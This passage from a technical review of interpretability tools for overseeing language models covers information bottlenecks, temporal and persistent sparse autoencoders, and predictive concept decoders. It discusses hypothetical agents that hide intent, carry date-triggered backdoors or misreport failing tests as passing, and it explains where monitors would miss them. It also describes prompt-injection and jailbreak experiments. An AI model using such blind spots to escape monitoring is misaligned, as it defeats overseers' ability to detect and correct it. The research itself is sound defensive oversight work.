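The agent may ask one question before the light changes. No two lights give the same answers, so none can be merged, and a model with ordinary probabilities needs four states to represent the light. But the agent can only ever use two numbers, the chance of "yes" to A and the chance of "yes" to B. Three states can carry these numbers if white is represented as red minus blue plus green. The chance of "yes" for white is then 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for A and 1 − 0 + 0 = 1 for B, both correct. This representation of white gives blue a probability of −1.

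Rosas and colleagues call such numbers quasi-probabilities, which may be negative but still add up to one. With them, a designer can always remove this kind of redundancy and reach the smallest possible number of states. The resulting model still gives correct probabilities for every outcome, but nobody can follow a run from state to state, because one can't draw a state with probability −1. If the designer instead requires a state that an agent could work out from the past, there is a unique smallest model, the $\epsilon$-transducer, which extends causal states to systems with actions.

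The theorem concerns models of an agent's surroundings, and "interpretable" has a narrow meaning in it. But a language model that receives messages and sends replies has the same mathematical form as those simulations, so the warning applies to it too. A tool that looks for the most compact predictive description of a subject model won't necessarily find variables that people can read. Rosas and colleagues also treat prediction and investigation as separate tasks. Someone investigating a bad outcome has to infer earlier states from later events, and a model built to predict later events can't always do that.

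### The information bottleneck

Any usable tool has to leave out some of what a perfect predictor would keep. The information bottleneck, a method proposed by Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, specifies what to leave out. Let $X$ be the data, $Y$ the thing to predict, and $T$ a summary of $X$. The method chooses the summary that minimises

$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(T;Y)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit in this section is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The first term measures how much information the summary stores about $X$, and the second measures how much it helps predict $Y$. The number $\beta$ weights the second term, so one nat of information about $Y$ offsets $\beta$ nats of storage. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, storing nothing is optimal, because a summary can't contain more information about $Y$ than it contains about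 $X$.

In the past-future version, $X$ is the history of a process and $Y$ is its future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, pointed out the connection with causal states, and Still and colleagues later made it exact for sequences. In the best summary, the probability of assigning history $x$ to group $t$ is

$$P(t\mid x)\;\propto\;P(t)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,D\big[P(Y\mid x)\,\|\,P(Y\mid t)\big]\big)$$

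where $D$ measures how badly the group's prediction fits the future that really follows from that history. At low $\beta$ a poor fit costs little, so histories with different futures share a group. As $\beta$ grows, each history goes to the group that fits it best, and in the limit the groups are exactly the causal states.

The formula has to keep some penalty on storage, however small. Without it, a summary that copies the entire history scores as well as the causal states, since both predict perfectly. Good prediction alone therefore doesn't single out any set of variables, and the preference for a small set comes from the bottleneck.

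A summary that is optimal in this sense need not describe any possible mechanism. Chung and Tiomkin (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck*, study linear systems, where the optimal summary has an explicit formula. In general, no real linear system would turn past inputs into future outputs the way the formula specifies. Engineers have to adjust the result to match a real system, which loses predictive information. Chung and Tiomkin avoid the problem by searching only among descriptions that a real system could produce.

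### Topic and intent

A bottleneck can discard the variable that an overseer needs. For example, suppose two independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) variables, "topic" and "intent", each with variance 1, describe a passage that a model is writing. Topic has a correlation of 0.95 with its own value in the next passage, and intent has a correlation of 0.30. These figures are invented, but they fit the idea that what an agent writes next usually shows its subject but often not its intent.

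Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, solved this kind of problem. Because topic and intent are independent, each can be treated separately. The best summary of a quantity $X$ is $T=aX+\text{noise}$, where the noise has variance 1, so the only choice is how large to make $a$. With $s=a^2$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$I(X;T)=\tfrac12\ln(1+s),\qquad I(T;Y)=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+s}{1+s(1-\rho^2)}$$

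At $s=0$, the summary ignores $X$. Increasing $s$ by a tiny amount $\delta$ raises the stored information by $\delta/2$ and the predictive information by $\rho^2\delta/2$. This is worthwhile only if $\beta\rho^2>1$, so $X$ enters the summary when $\beta$ passes $1/\rho^2$. Above that point, the best choice is $s=(\beta\rho^2-1)/(1-\rho^2)$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the predictive information approaches $-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)$.

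| | Topic | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with its own future | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Total information about the future | 1.16 nats | 0.05 nats |
| Enters the summary when β exceeds | 1.11 | 11.1 |
| Information kept at β = 5 | 1.05 nats | none |
| Information kept at β = 20 | 1.14 nats | 0.02 nats |

For every $\beta$ between 1.11 and 11.1, the optimal summary contains topic and nothing about intent. At $\beta=11$ it captures 92% of the predictive information in topic and intent combined, so someone who judged the tool by its predictions would find it excellent. *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) finds that the sharp thresholds stay in the same places for the whole Rényi family of information measures, which includes the standard one used here.

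Other criteria could rank topic and intent the other way round. If intent had a variance of 4 in the activations and topic had a variance of 1, a reconstruction objective with room for one number would keep intent, because this removes 4 units of squared error instead of 1. The information bottleneck would still keep topic, since rescaling a variable doesn't change mutual information. If the two had equal variance again, but an error about intent did the overseer 100 times as much harm as an equal error about topic, an overseer with room for one number should keep intent. The bottleneck's formula doesn't include the harm errors do, so that harm doesn't affect what the bottleneck keeps.

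Scale does matter for the many practical tools that predict future activations and measure squared error. For these tools, keeping a variable reduces the error by $\rho^2$ times the variable's variance. The reduction is 0.90 for topic and 0.09 times intent's variance for intent, so intent would need about ten times topic's variance to rank above it.

The example depends heavily on how far ahead the predictor has to predict. Suppose that intent stays fixed for a long task, and that each of the next 100 passages gives a separate, equally weak indication of it. Together, the passages would carry $\tfrac12\ln(1+100\times 0.09/0.91)$, or about 1.19 nats, of information about intent, which would then enter the summary at a $\beta$ of only 1.10. A short prediction target can therefore make a lasting intention look unimportant even when it is one of the most useful things to know about the whole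 task.

An experiment on text offers a partial check, since its hidden variable was about as weak. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write ordinary passages while steering it at every token along one of eight SAE directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then moved to a neighbour on a ring. Each token provided only about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence about which direction was active. A small transformer trained on the resulting 102 million tokens learned to track the active direction. A linear probe on its activations identified the direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process and 12.5% for random guessing.

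The network also arranged the eight directions in the correct ring order. But once Jerpelea excluded tokens that might still carry traces of an earlier state, this order did not show up in the two dimensions of greatest variance. It appeared only in a search specifically for a ring, which ranked the true order first among 2,520 possible ones. Jerpelea attributes this to ordinary features of language taking up most of the activations. A large network can therefore keep a weak variable that a tool reporting only the strongest patterns would miss, and Jerpelea could find this one because the experiment had planted it.

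### Rare variables

Training objectives average over tokens, so a variable's contribution depends on how often it acts as well as how strongly. A variable that shifts the model's predictions by 5 nats whenever it acts can make a very unlikely word likely. But if it acts on only one token in 100,000, it adds an average of 0.00005 nats per token, about a thousandth of what intent carried in the Gaussian example. A hidden instruction that a model follows only in unusual circumstances could easily be this rare.

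An ideal information bottleneck would not drop the variable just because it is rare. A yes-or-no signal that is almost always "no" takes very little storage, here about 0.000125 nats per token. Its predictive value would outweigh that storage once $\beta$ passed about 2.5, well below the value at which intent would enter the summary. But real tools seldom penalize storage in this way. An SAE has a fixed number of features, and each takes up one place whether it is active on every page or once in a thousand pages. Features that reduce the average error more will therefore tend to displace a rare one. Training also provides few examples from which to learn the rare one.

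Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, saw a similar effect in a large model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, and report that the rarer a concept is, the larger an SAE generally has to be to have a feature for it. An SAE's reconstruction error, like a prediction error, is an average over tokens. In a sample of 10 million tokens, 2% of the features in the smallest SAE never became active, compared with 65% in the largest, so making the SAE 32 times larger gave only about 11 times as many features that became active.

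Later designs such as the top-k SAE have changed the penalty but still minimise an average error, and rare features remain the least stable between training runs. An overseer can make a variable more useful for prediction by choosing training data in which it acts more often. If the variable in the example acted on one token in 100 instead of one in 100,000, it would be worth 0.05 nats per token. But to collect such data, the overseer needs some idea of when the variable acts.

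### Models that behave identically on the data

A predictor gains nothing from storing a variable that never affects the data, however much capacity it has. Suppose two coding agents write exactly the same output in every recorded situation. The first is honest. The second would insert a security flaw if the date were later than a certain day, but no record contains such a date. Knowing which agent wrote the recorded text would not help predict it, so storing that fact would use capacity without any benefit at any value of $\beta$. In the Gaussian example, by contrast, intent did enter the summary at $\beta = 11.1$. As with the CoinRun agent, more records of the same kind would not help.

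Predicting activations instead of text helps in some cases. The second agent has to compare the date with its target day and the first does not, so their activations may differ even though their output is the same. Someone with both agents could look for the difference. This is harder with only the second agent, because the result of the comparison is "not yet" in every record. Since that result never changes, a tool trained on those records can predict the activations without representing it. The tool might well represent the date, which does change, but many harmless programs also read the date.

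The overseer could also run the agent with different dates. Littman and Sutton use this kind of conditional prediction to define a state, and the test would expose the second agent at once. But the test depends on someone thinking to vary the date, out of all the conditions that might trigger bad behaviour.

In other cases, reading the features is enough. For example, a classifier might be trained to sort short biographies into nurses and professors, using examples in which every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. A classifier that relies on gender and one that relies on profession would give identical answers on these examples. But a person who found that the classifier depended on features for "she" and "her" would know which one they had, without needing a biography of a male nurse. This works because people can easily tell words about gender from words about work. It would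 be much harder to distinguish a model that reports what is true from one that reports what a careful human would believe. The features for truth and for human belief might be active on the same statements and receive the same label, "true". To separate them, the overseer would need statements that careful people get wrong, and would need to know that those people are wrong.

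## Features learned by predicting activations over time

An ordinary SAE processes one activation at a time, although neighbouring activations in a text have much in common. Lubana and colleagues measured this overlap by approximating the activation at one token with a weighted sum of the activations at earlier tokens. With 500 tokens of context, the best approximation explained up to 80% of the variance. Some of that would be explained by chance, since in a model such as Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 entries, 500 unrelated directions would capture about 22% of a random vector. The rest reflects information that the model carries from token to token, and several recent methods use this continuity to choose their features.

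### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues argue that an ordinary SAE assumes there is no such continuity. Its training loss adds a reconstruction error to a sparsity penalty $R$. Minimising the sum is equivalent to finding the most probable feature strengths under a prior, which is an assumption about which strengths are likely before any data come in. The penalty determines the prior. Because the penalty is a sum with one term per token, the prior is a product:

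$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t R(z_t)\Big)=\prod_t \exp\big(-\lambda R(z_t)\big)$$

Variables are independent when their joint probability is a product of this kind. The factors also have the same form, so under the prior the expected number of active features is the same at the first token as at the thousandth. But in the models Lubana and colleagues examined, the number of dimensions needed to describe an activation rose steadily through the text.

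Data can outweigh a prior, so an SAE may still find a feature for a lasting topic if each activation contains the topic. But the loss does not favor using the same features for the topic at consecutive tokens.

Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation $x_t$ in two. An attention layer compares the current activation with the earlier ones and forms a weighted average of their feature strengths. This average, $z_{p,t}$, is the predictable code. The method then subtracts what the predictable code explains, and a top-k SAE describes the remainder with a few features, the novel code $z_{n,t}$. Both codes use the same dictionary of directions $D$, and training minimises

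$$\frac1T\sum_t \big\lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t}+z_{n,t})\big\rVert_2^2+\lambda R(z_{n,t})$$

Only the novel code has to be sparse. On web text, the method's reconstruction error was 0.139, matching the best ordinary SAE in the comparison. The predictable and novel components were nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of −0.02. The predictable component is large and steady, so it supplied about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17% of the variance. The novel component, which follows the changes from word to word, explained about 65%.

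Another measurement supports this reading. Lubana and colleagues split the activations into a slowly changing part and a rapidly changing part of equal energy, then scored how closely each part matched the codes, with 1 being a perfect match. The predictable code scored 0.75 against the slow part and 0.18 against the fast part, and the novel code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they match the fast part more closely.

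They ran three main tests on text:

- **Story events.** In 50 synthetic stories with clear event boundaries, two tokens from the same event had similar predictable codes and two tokens from different events did not. Ordinary SAE codes showed little similarity in either case and grouped tokens mostly by the word itself.
- **Garden-path sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb, although a reader first takes it for a noun. The predictable code grouped the words according to the correct reading, while SAE codes followed the misleading one. The test used 50 such sentences and 50 unambiguous controls, such as "The sailors man the boat".
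- **Dialogue.** Across 1,000 chat conversations, the predictable code separated the user's words from the assistant's and changed smoothly within a conversation. No other code did both, although the researchers had trained all of them on a version of the model without chat training.

These results mostly show that the codes are arranged sensibly, which is weaker than showing that the subject model uses them. A fourth experiment came closer to showing use. The model read a random walk on a small graph whose nodes were named with ordinary words, and the researchers replaced the code at the last token with another node's code. For four of nine target nodes, replacing the predictable code changed the model's next-word predictions as the graph implied. Replacing the other codes never had this effect. The method also has a limited range, because about four fifths of the way through a Llama model's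 layers, the predictable component no longer dominated.

"Predictable" here means predictable from the past. The attention layer even uses the current activation to select the relevant earlier tokens, so the method explains the current activation more than it forecasts it. The information bottleneck instead keeps variables that help predict the future, so the two criteria can favor different variables. When a coding agent finishes one file and opens another, the subject of the first file is easy to predict from context but may be irrelevant to the next hundred lines. If the agent decides at that moment to leave out a safety check, the decision may be absent from every earlier activation and still determine what the agent writes next. Temporal Feature Analysis would keep such a decision only in its novel code.

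### Neighbouring tokens and learned timescales

Other methods change the SAE itself. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, set aside 20% of the features for high-level information and trained them to stay similar from one token to the next. These features have to reconstruct the activation as well as they can alone, and all the features together have to reconstruct it in full. A contrastive loss is added to the two reconstruction errors:

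$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}=-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z^{(i)}_t,z^{(i)}_{t-1}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z^{(i)}_t,z^{(j)}_{t-1}\big)}\;+\;\text{(the same with the two tokens swapped)}$$

Here $z^{(i)}_t$ is the high-level code at token $t$ of the $i$-th sample, $s$ is cosine similarity, and $N$ is the number of samples in a training batch. The loss is low when a token's code resembles its neighbour's code more than it resembles codes from other samples. Without the comparison to other samples, features that never changed would minimise the loss.

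On Gemma 2 2B, a temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, about the same as ordinary SAEs. Its features were better for identifying the subject of an exam question and for telling which question a token came from. What the features capture depends on which tokens the loss compares. When Bhalla and colleagues compared each token with a random earlier one instead of its immediate neighbour, accuracy at identifying the source text rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy at identifying parts of speech fell by 10.

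In a safety case study, the researchers compared the replies that human raters had chosen and rejected in Anthropic's data on harmful requests. As expected, features for crime and violence were more active in the rejected replies. So were features for formal language and quotations, which looked irrelevant but led the researchers to a flaw in the data. Raters often had to choose between a long harmful answer and a short incoherent one, and they preferred the short one. An overseer could use this comparison to check training data, but it shows what the replies contain, not why a model wrote them.

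Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid deciding in advance which features should be slow. Their SAE keeps a running state $h_j$ for each feature $j$ and updates it with the feature's new activation $a_j$:

$$h_{j,t}=a_{j,t}+\lambda_j\,\big(h_{j,t-1}-a_{j,t}\big)$$

The decoder reconstructs the current activation from these states, and training on the reconstruction error sets each $\lambda_j$ between 0 and 0.999. At $\lambda_j=0.5$ the state halves with every token, while at 0.99 it takes about 69 tokens to halve. Most features were fast, but a small group were very slow. On Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions explained 73% of the variance, matching the best ordinary SAE. Fast features tended to fire on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Fast features were also easier to explain, scoring 0.89 on an automated test against 0.79 for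 slow ones. However, the slowest features identified the current subject nearly as well as features the researchers had selected using subject labels.

Luo and colleagues also retrained the temporal SAE of Bhalla and colleagues. In the small model Pythia-160M, the SAE's high-level features changed less smoothly than its low-level ones, the reverse of the original result. The two studies agreed on Gemma. The persistent SAE reconstructed activations more accurately than Temporal Feature Analysis at an equal budget. It adds about 16,000 parameters, while the attention layer in Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion.

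Their safety test used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads. Gemma 2 2B acted as a monitor, rereading records of another model's work as an agent. The researchers trained a linear probe to detect the injection at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later. They used only attacks that had failed, so the agent's harmful actions could not reveal the injection to the probe. Fast features and ordinary SAEs detected the injection best where it ended, but their accuracy then fell towards chance, while slow features retained a clearer signal. Pushing the monitor's activations along the slow features' directions also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether it reported an injection. Because this intervention was on the monitor, it does not show that the agent used a similar memory.

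### Passages and turns

A method can also give a whole passage a single description. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged the activations of Qwen3.5-9B over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. If $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the averages for two adjacent chunks and $\hat y$ is the SAE's output, their two basic losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}}=\lVert\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}=\tfrac12\big(\lVert\hat y(\mu_A)-\mu_B\rVert_2^2+\lVert\hat y(\mu_B)-\mu_A\rVert_2^2\big)$$

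leaving out a small term that revives unused features. A third version combines the two targets. The subject model reads each chunk separately, so neither average contains information copied from the other.

In a random sample of 1,000 features, 34.8% of those from the first loss represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE. Features from the second loss were best at matching passages from the same document that shared few words, ranking the right partner in the top five 77.0% of the time, against 64.1% for a temporal SAE. But features from the first loss were better at detecting backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan for another. With cue words such as "wait" removed, they detected 66% of cases, while the token-level SAEs detected under 5%. This suggests that describing a longer span can help even without a predictive target. Because the second loss predicts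 in both directions, it favours what two passages share over what the first contributes to the second.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, averaged over a whole turn of conversation. Their loss is the ordinary reconstruction error applied to the average activation $\bar x$:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert \bar x-D(E(\bar x))\rVert_2^2$$

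A language model judged which of two feature lists described a turn more completely, and it preferred the turn-averaged list in 87.9% of comparisons. Identifying the turn among ten candidates succeeded 73.9% of the time with the turn-averaged list and 95.0% of the time with a list of the strongest per-token features. Averaging preserves the general character of a turn but loses some of the details that distinguish it from other turns.

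The general character of a turn can matter to an overseer. When a model incorrectly wrote that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9, turn-averaged features included one for incorrect answers to such puzzles, while the per-token features covered only digits and arithmetic. Der and colleagues also traced a 14-turn conversation in which a model went from refusing requests to complying and finally to repeating itself. A feature for jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safety rules) contributed heavily to the final output, and they found no equivalent in the per-token SAE. The researchers picked both examples and assembled the trace partly by hand. In a broader check, changing a source feature altered later features in the direction the traces implied, but the effect sizes matched less closely than for per-token features.

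Training an SAE on a turn's average activation biases it against variables that are active only briefly. Suppose a variable is active with strength $a$ on only 3 tokens of a 300-token turn. Omitting it from a per-token SAE adds $0.01a^2$ to the average squared error. In the turn's average activation, its strength is only $0.01a$, so omitting it adds $0.0001a^2$, a hundred times less. Omitting a variable that is active throughout the turn adds $a^2$ in both cases. A persistent SAE has a similar bias within each slow feature. At $\lambda_j=0.99$, a one-token activation enters the state at 1% of its strength.

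### When slow features crowd out the rest

Research on video shows how far a preference for slow variables can go. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns an encoder $f$ and a predictor $g$ together by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(x_t))-f(x_{t+1})\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(f(x_t))$$

where $x_t$ is one video frame, or a few. The encoder produces the target as well as the input, so it could reach zero prediction error by giving every frame the same description. The second term prevents this by making the descriptions vary across the data. In many designs, it doesn't require them to vary over time.

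*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) demonstrated this weakness with videos of a dot moving over a noisy background. A linear probe could recover the dot's position from the JEPAs' learned description when the noise changed in every frame, but not when each video kept the same noise pattern, even after separate tuning for each noise level. Models trained to reconstruct the image still captured the dot's position unless the noise was very bright.

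The failure occurs because an encoder can reach a total loss of zero, the lowest possible, by copying the background noise and ignoring the dot. The noise is the same in every frame of a video, so the predictor can predict it without error by repeating its input. The noise also differs from video to video and its values are independent, which satisfies the requirement that descriptions vary. Sobal and colleagues suggested that a system trained on dashboard videos might similarly learn cloud patterns instead of the behaviour of traffic.

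Later work found the same weakness in newer systems. *MotionJEPA* (Karmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained several of these systems on the video game Pong and probed them for the ball, the bats and the score. Probe error is scaled so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
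| LeWorldModel, tuned for Pong | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| SMWM, which infers the player's actions | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

The description had 192 dimensions and the game only six variables, so lack of space was not the cause. Tuning mostly solved the problem in Pong, but in a golf game the tuned LeWorldModel still lost two of four features completely. MotionJEPA also requires the descriptions of two consecutive frames to predict an encoding of the difference between the frames, which rewards the encoder for keeping information about whatever moved.

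*Slow-Feature Goal Scoring for Planning and Steering Manipulation Policies with World Models* (2026) repeated the fixed-noise test with LeWorldModel on a robot task, and a linear probe could then recover neither the arm's position nor the cube's. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) describes a two-ball task in which the model's representation tracked the ball that moved by itself but not the one it had to control.

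Slowness is only part of the explanation. Pendharkar's *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) tested a cue that changed unpredictably but determined which action earned a reward. Four predictive objectives that did not use the reward all lost the cue, and probes recovered it about 51% of the time, close to chance. An objective that included the reward kept the cue perfectly. Reconstruction also kept it, along with every irrelevant distractor.

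Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, explain these results together. They proved that an ideally trained JEPA chooses features as a set. Among the sets $S$ that fit its description, it selects one that maximises

$$I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

the information that the set's current values $Y_t(S)$ carry about its own next values. A traffic light that changes at random can't predict its own next colour, but it can earn a place by predicting whether a cyclist will stop. Levy and colleagues tested this with small images in which a random light determined, with adjustable reliability, which of two pictures would change next. The more reliable the light was, the better probes could recover it. Pendharkar's cue predicted nothing else in the images, so it had no such value.

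The SAEs described above are less exposed to this failure because their reconstruction targets come from the subject model, so they can't replace them with easier ones. The temporal SAE's contrastive loss is closer to a JEPA, since it compares two codes that the SAE itself produces. Encoding anything that stays constant within a text and differs between texts, such as topic or writing style, will lower that loss. Only the reconstruction terms force the SAE to keep other information.

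### Where an intention would fall

Bhalla and colleagues assume that some variables, including a speaker's intent, stay stable across a text, but they do not establish this. The assumption is plausible for a standing goal. If an agent carries a hidden side task in its activations throughout a session, Temporal Feature Analysis should place the task in the predictable component after the first few tokens, and a persistent SAE could give it a long timescale. But a model might instead store a long-held goal in its weights and draw on it only when a relevant choice comes up. Der and colleagues observe that conceptual features often fire at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly, and a goal that behaved this way would leave only brief traces in the activations.

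These methods can also miss a goal that never changes. Most SAE decoders add a fixed vector to every reconstruction, and this vector can absorb anything present in all the activations. If a model had the same goal in every text, the SAE might not need a feature for it. The goal would not help lower the contrastive loss either, because it would not distinguish one text from another. These methods suit goals that stay the same within a conversation but differ between conversations, such as a side task that only some prompts assign.

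A momentary decision to mislead would first appear in the novel component. Suppose an agent decides at token 400 to report that failing tests have passed, and nothing earlier in the session predicts this. If the model continues to represent the decision, later activations will contain it too, and the attention layer can then retrieve it from token 400, so it moves into the predictable component. If the model acts on the decision at once and then stops representing it, the decision stays in the novel component, and averaging over the turn nearly erases it. Lubana and colleagues found a feature labelled "Manipulation" in the novel code, but it fires on phrases and contexts related to manipulation, which is not evidence that the model intends to manipulate anyone.

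An overseer therefore has reason to watch the novel component to catch a decision as the model makes it, and the predictable component to see whether the decision lasts. The prompt-injection results support watching both, since fast features detected the injection and slow features retained information about it. But these results may not extend to an agent's private decisions, which, unlike injected instructions, may not appear in the text that the monitor reads.

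## Decoders trained to predict text and behaviour

An overseer would usually rather ask a question than read a list of feature strengths. Several methods therefore train a second language model, the decoder, to read a subject model's activations and reply in words. Most of these decoders learn partly by predicting text, which is plentiful and needs no labels. The information they learn to extract from the activations therefore depends on what helps them predict that text.

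### The Predictive Concept Decoder

The Predictive Concept Decoder (PCD) of Huang and colleagues has an encoder that reduces each activation to a few features and a decoder that receives only those features. The encoder is a single linear layer. For the activation $a$ at one token, it computes

$$E(a)=W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+b\big)$$

Each of the 32,768 rows of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the product gives every feature a strength. TopK keeps the 16 largest strengths, as in a top-k SAE. $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a vector, which enters the decoder in place of a token. The decoder is a copy of the subject model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a small set of extra trainable weights.

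To train both parts, Huang and colleagues cut passages of web text into three consecutive pieces of 16 tokens. The subject model reads the first two pieces. The encoder compresses its layer-15 activations at the second piece, $a_1,\dots,a_{16}$, and the decoder has to predict the third piece, $s_1,\dots,s_{16}$. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{t=1}^{16}\log p\big(s_t\mid s_1,\dots,s_{t-1},\,E(a_1),\dots,E(a_{16})\big)$$

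The decoder never receives the first two pieces as text, so it can get information about them only through the features. In a second stage, the researchers freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as the user's employment or marital status.

The encoder never receives the question, so it can't learn to select features that serve only that question and has to choose features that are useful for many. A person can then check the decoder's answer against a list of features that doesn't depend on the question. During the first stage, the part of the third piece that the decoder has already received serves as the question, and the next token is the answer.

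Over long training runs, many features became inactive, meaning they no longer appeared among the top 16 for any token. By 72 million tokens, nearly a third were inactive. Huang and colleagues added a second loss that pushes inactive features towards the activations they come closest to matching, which kept over 90% of the features active.

The first stage teaches the decoder little about the subject model's behaviour. People wrote the web text, and the subject model reads it as a user's message, so the loss never depends on anything the subject model chose to do. Huang and colleagues also tried training the decoder to match the subject model's own predictions for the third piece, but the features then stopped improving sooner. The target is also only 16 tokens long, which makes a lasting intention look less important than it is, as in the Gaussian example.

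### Four objectives on the same data

A PCD differs from an SAE in several ways at once. It has a language model as its decoder, it predicts text instead of activations, and it predicts what comes later instead of what is present now. To find out which difference matters, Huang and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs and two intermediate kinds on the same web text. The intermediate kinds are hybrid, or output-matching, SAEs, which minimise

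$$\mathcal{L}=D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p'\big)$$

Here $p$ is the next-token distribution with the original activation, $p'$ is the distribution with the rebuilt activation in its place, and the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero only when the two distributions are identical. One version compares outputs at the tokens whose activations it rebuilt, and the other compares them at the 16 tokens that follow.

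The researchers scored each set of features on interpretability and coverage. For interpretability, they measured how well a language model can predict, from a feature's label, where the feature will be active in new passages. For coverage, they looked for the single feature that best separates users who differ in an attribute, such as married and divorced users.

| Method | What training rewards | Effect of more training data |
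|---|---|---|
| SAE | An accurate copy of the activation | Keeps improving, especially with 50 active features |
| Output-matching SAE, current tokens | Unchanged output at the same tokens | Levels off at about 72 million tokens, and coverage falls |
| Output-matching SAE, later tokens | Unchanged output at the next 16 tokens | Levels off at about 72 million tokens, and coverage falls |
| PCD | Correct prediction of the next 16 tokens | Ahead of the SAEs below 36 million tokens, then levels off near 100 million |

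Both output-matching SAEs levelled off like the PCD although they had no language model as a decoder, so the decoder can't be the main cause. One of them used only current tokens, so predicting the future can't be the cause either. All three methods use a loss that depends on text or output probabilities. Huang and colleagues suggest that this kind of loss may be so easy to satisfy that the encoder soon stops learning anything new from it.

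The fall in coverage fits information bottleneck theory. A user's marital status seldom changes the next few words of a web page, so training with a loss based on those words is unlikely to produce a feature for it. The SAE's reconstruction objective did better in this comparison for an overseer interested in facts that rarely show in the text.

The PCD's features had a different advantage, which was that its decoder could use them to answer questions about gender and age that had been held out from its training. From 36 million tokens onwards, it did about as well on these questions as a similar decoder that received the full activations. A decoder that received an SAE's features did poorly, so the PCD's encoder had learned to pass on information in a form that its own decoder could use.

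People can't always use information in that form. In one test, the subject model was told that the user had "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user then asked about hormonal imbalances. The relevant features had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could infer from these features that the model assumed a male user, but a person reading the labels might think someone had mentioned Jeff.

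### Jailbreaks, hints and injected concepts

Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could reveal things the subject model does not report about itself. They began with three kinds of jailbreak, each applied to 50 harmful requests that Llama normally refuses. They gave the decoder activations from the prompt but not the reply, and asked it what the assistant was thinking about. They counted an answer as showing awareness only if it named the whole harmful action. For each method, they used whichever of three phrasings of the question worked best.

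The "Dream" jailbreak hides the request in a story about a student who dreams of a lesson. The PCD named the harmful action in 50% of cases. A decoder without a bottleneck did so in under 30%, as did the subject model when questioned directly. The "3 Words" jailbreak breaks the request into separate words. The PCD did much worse on this one, but removing its bottleneck at test time more than tripled how often it named the harmful action, even though the decoder had never trained on uncompressed activations, which should have made them harder to decode. The encoder had therefore dropped information about the harmful request that was present in the activations.

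Loosening the bottleneck to pass on 32 features instead of 16 raised awareness, but passing on 64 sometimes lowered it, probably because the input differed too much from what the decoder had trained on. More training data also helped, though on "3 Words" awareness clearly improved only at 72 million tokens. A bottleneck can thus leave out a safety-relevant fact at one stage of training and include it at a later one, while the prediction loss falls steadily throughout.

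In the second test, the subject model had to name a large prime number, such as the 9,950th. The researchers confirmed that it could not do this unaided, then gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut" and told it to pretend it had worked the answer out. When asked, the model usually claimed to have used a clever method. Decoders revealed the hint much more often than the model did, and the PCD without its bottleneck did best. But the prompt described both the shortcut and the instruction to pretend. One of the PCD's answers, "It's recommended to pretend the assistant figured it out itself", closely follows the prompt's wording. A decoder could give this answer by recovering the prompt, without detecting that the model had used the hint.

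The third test avoids this problem. For each of 58 concepts, including oceans, betrayal and denim, the researchers took the activations for a passage that hinted at the concept and subtracted those for a similar passage that did not. They added the difference to the subject model's activations while it read the message "Hi." Although the PCD had never trained on altered activations, it named the injected concept far more often than either the subject model or a decoder trained without a bottleneck.

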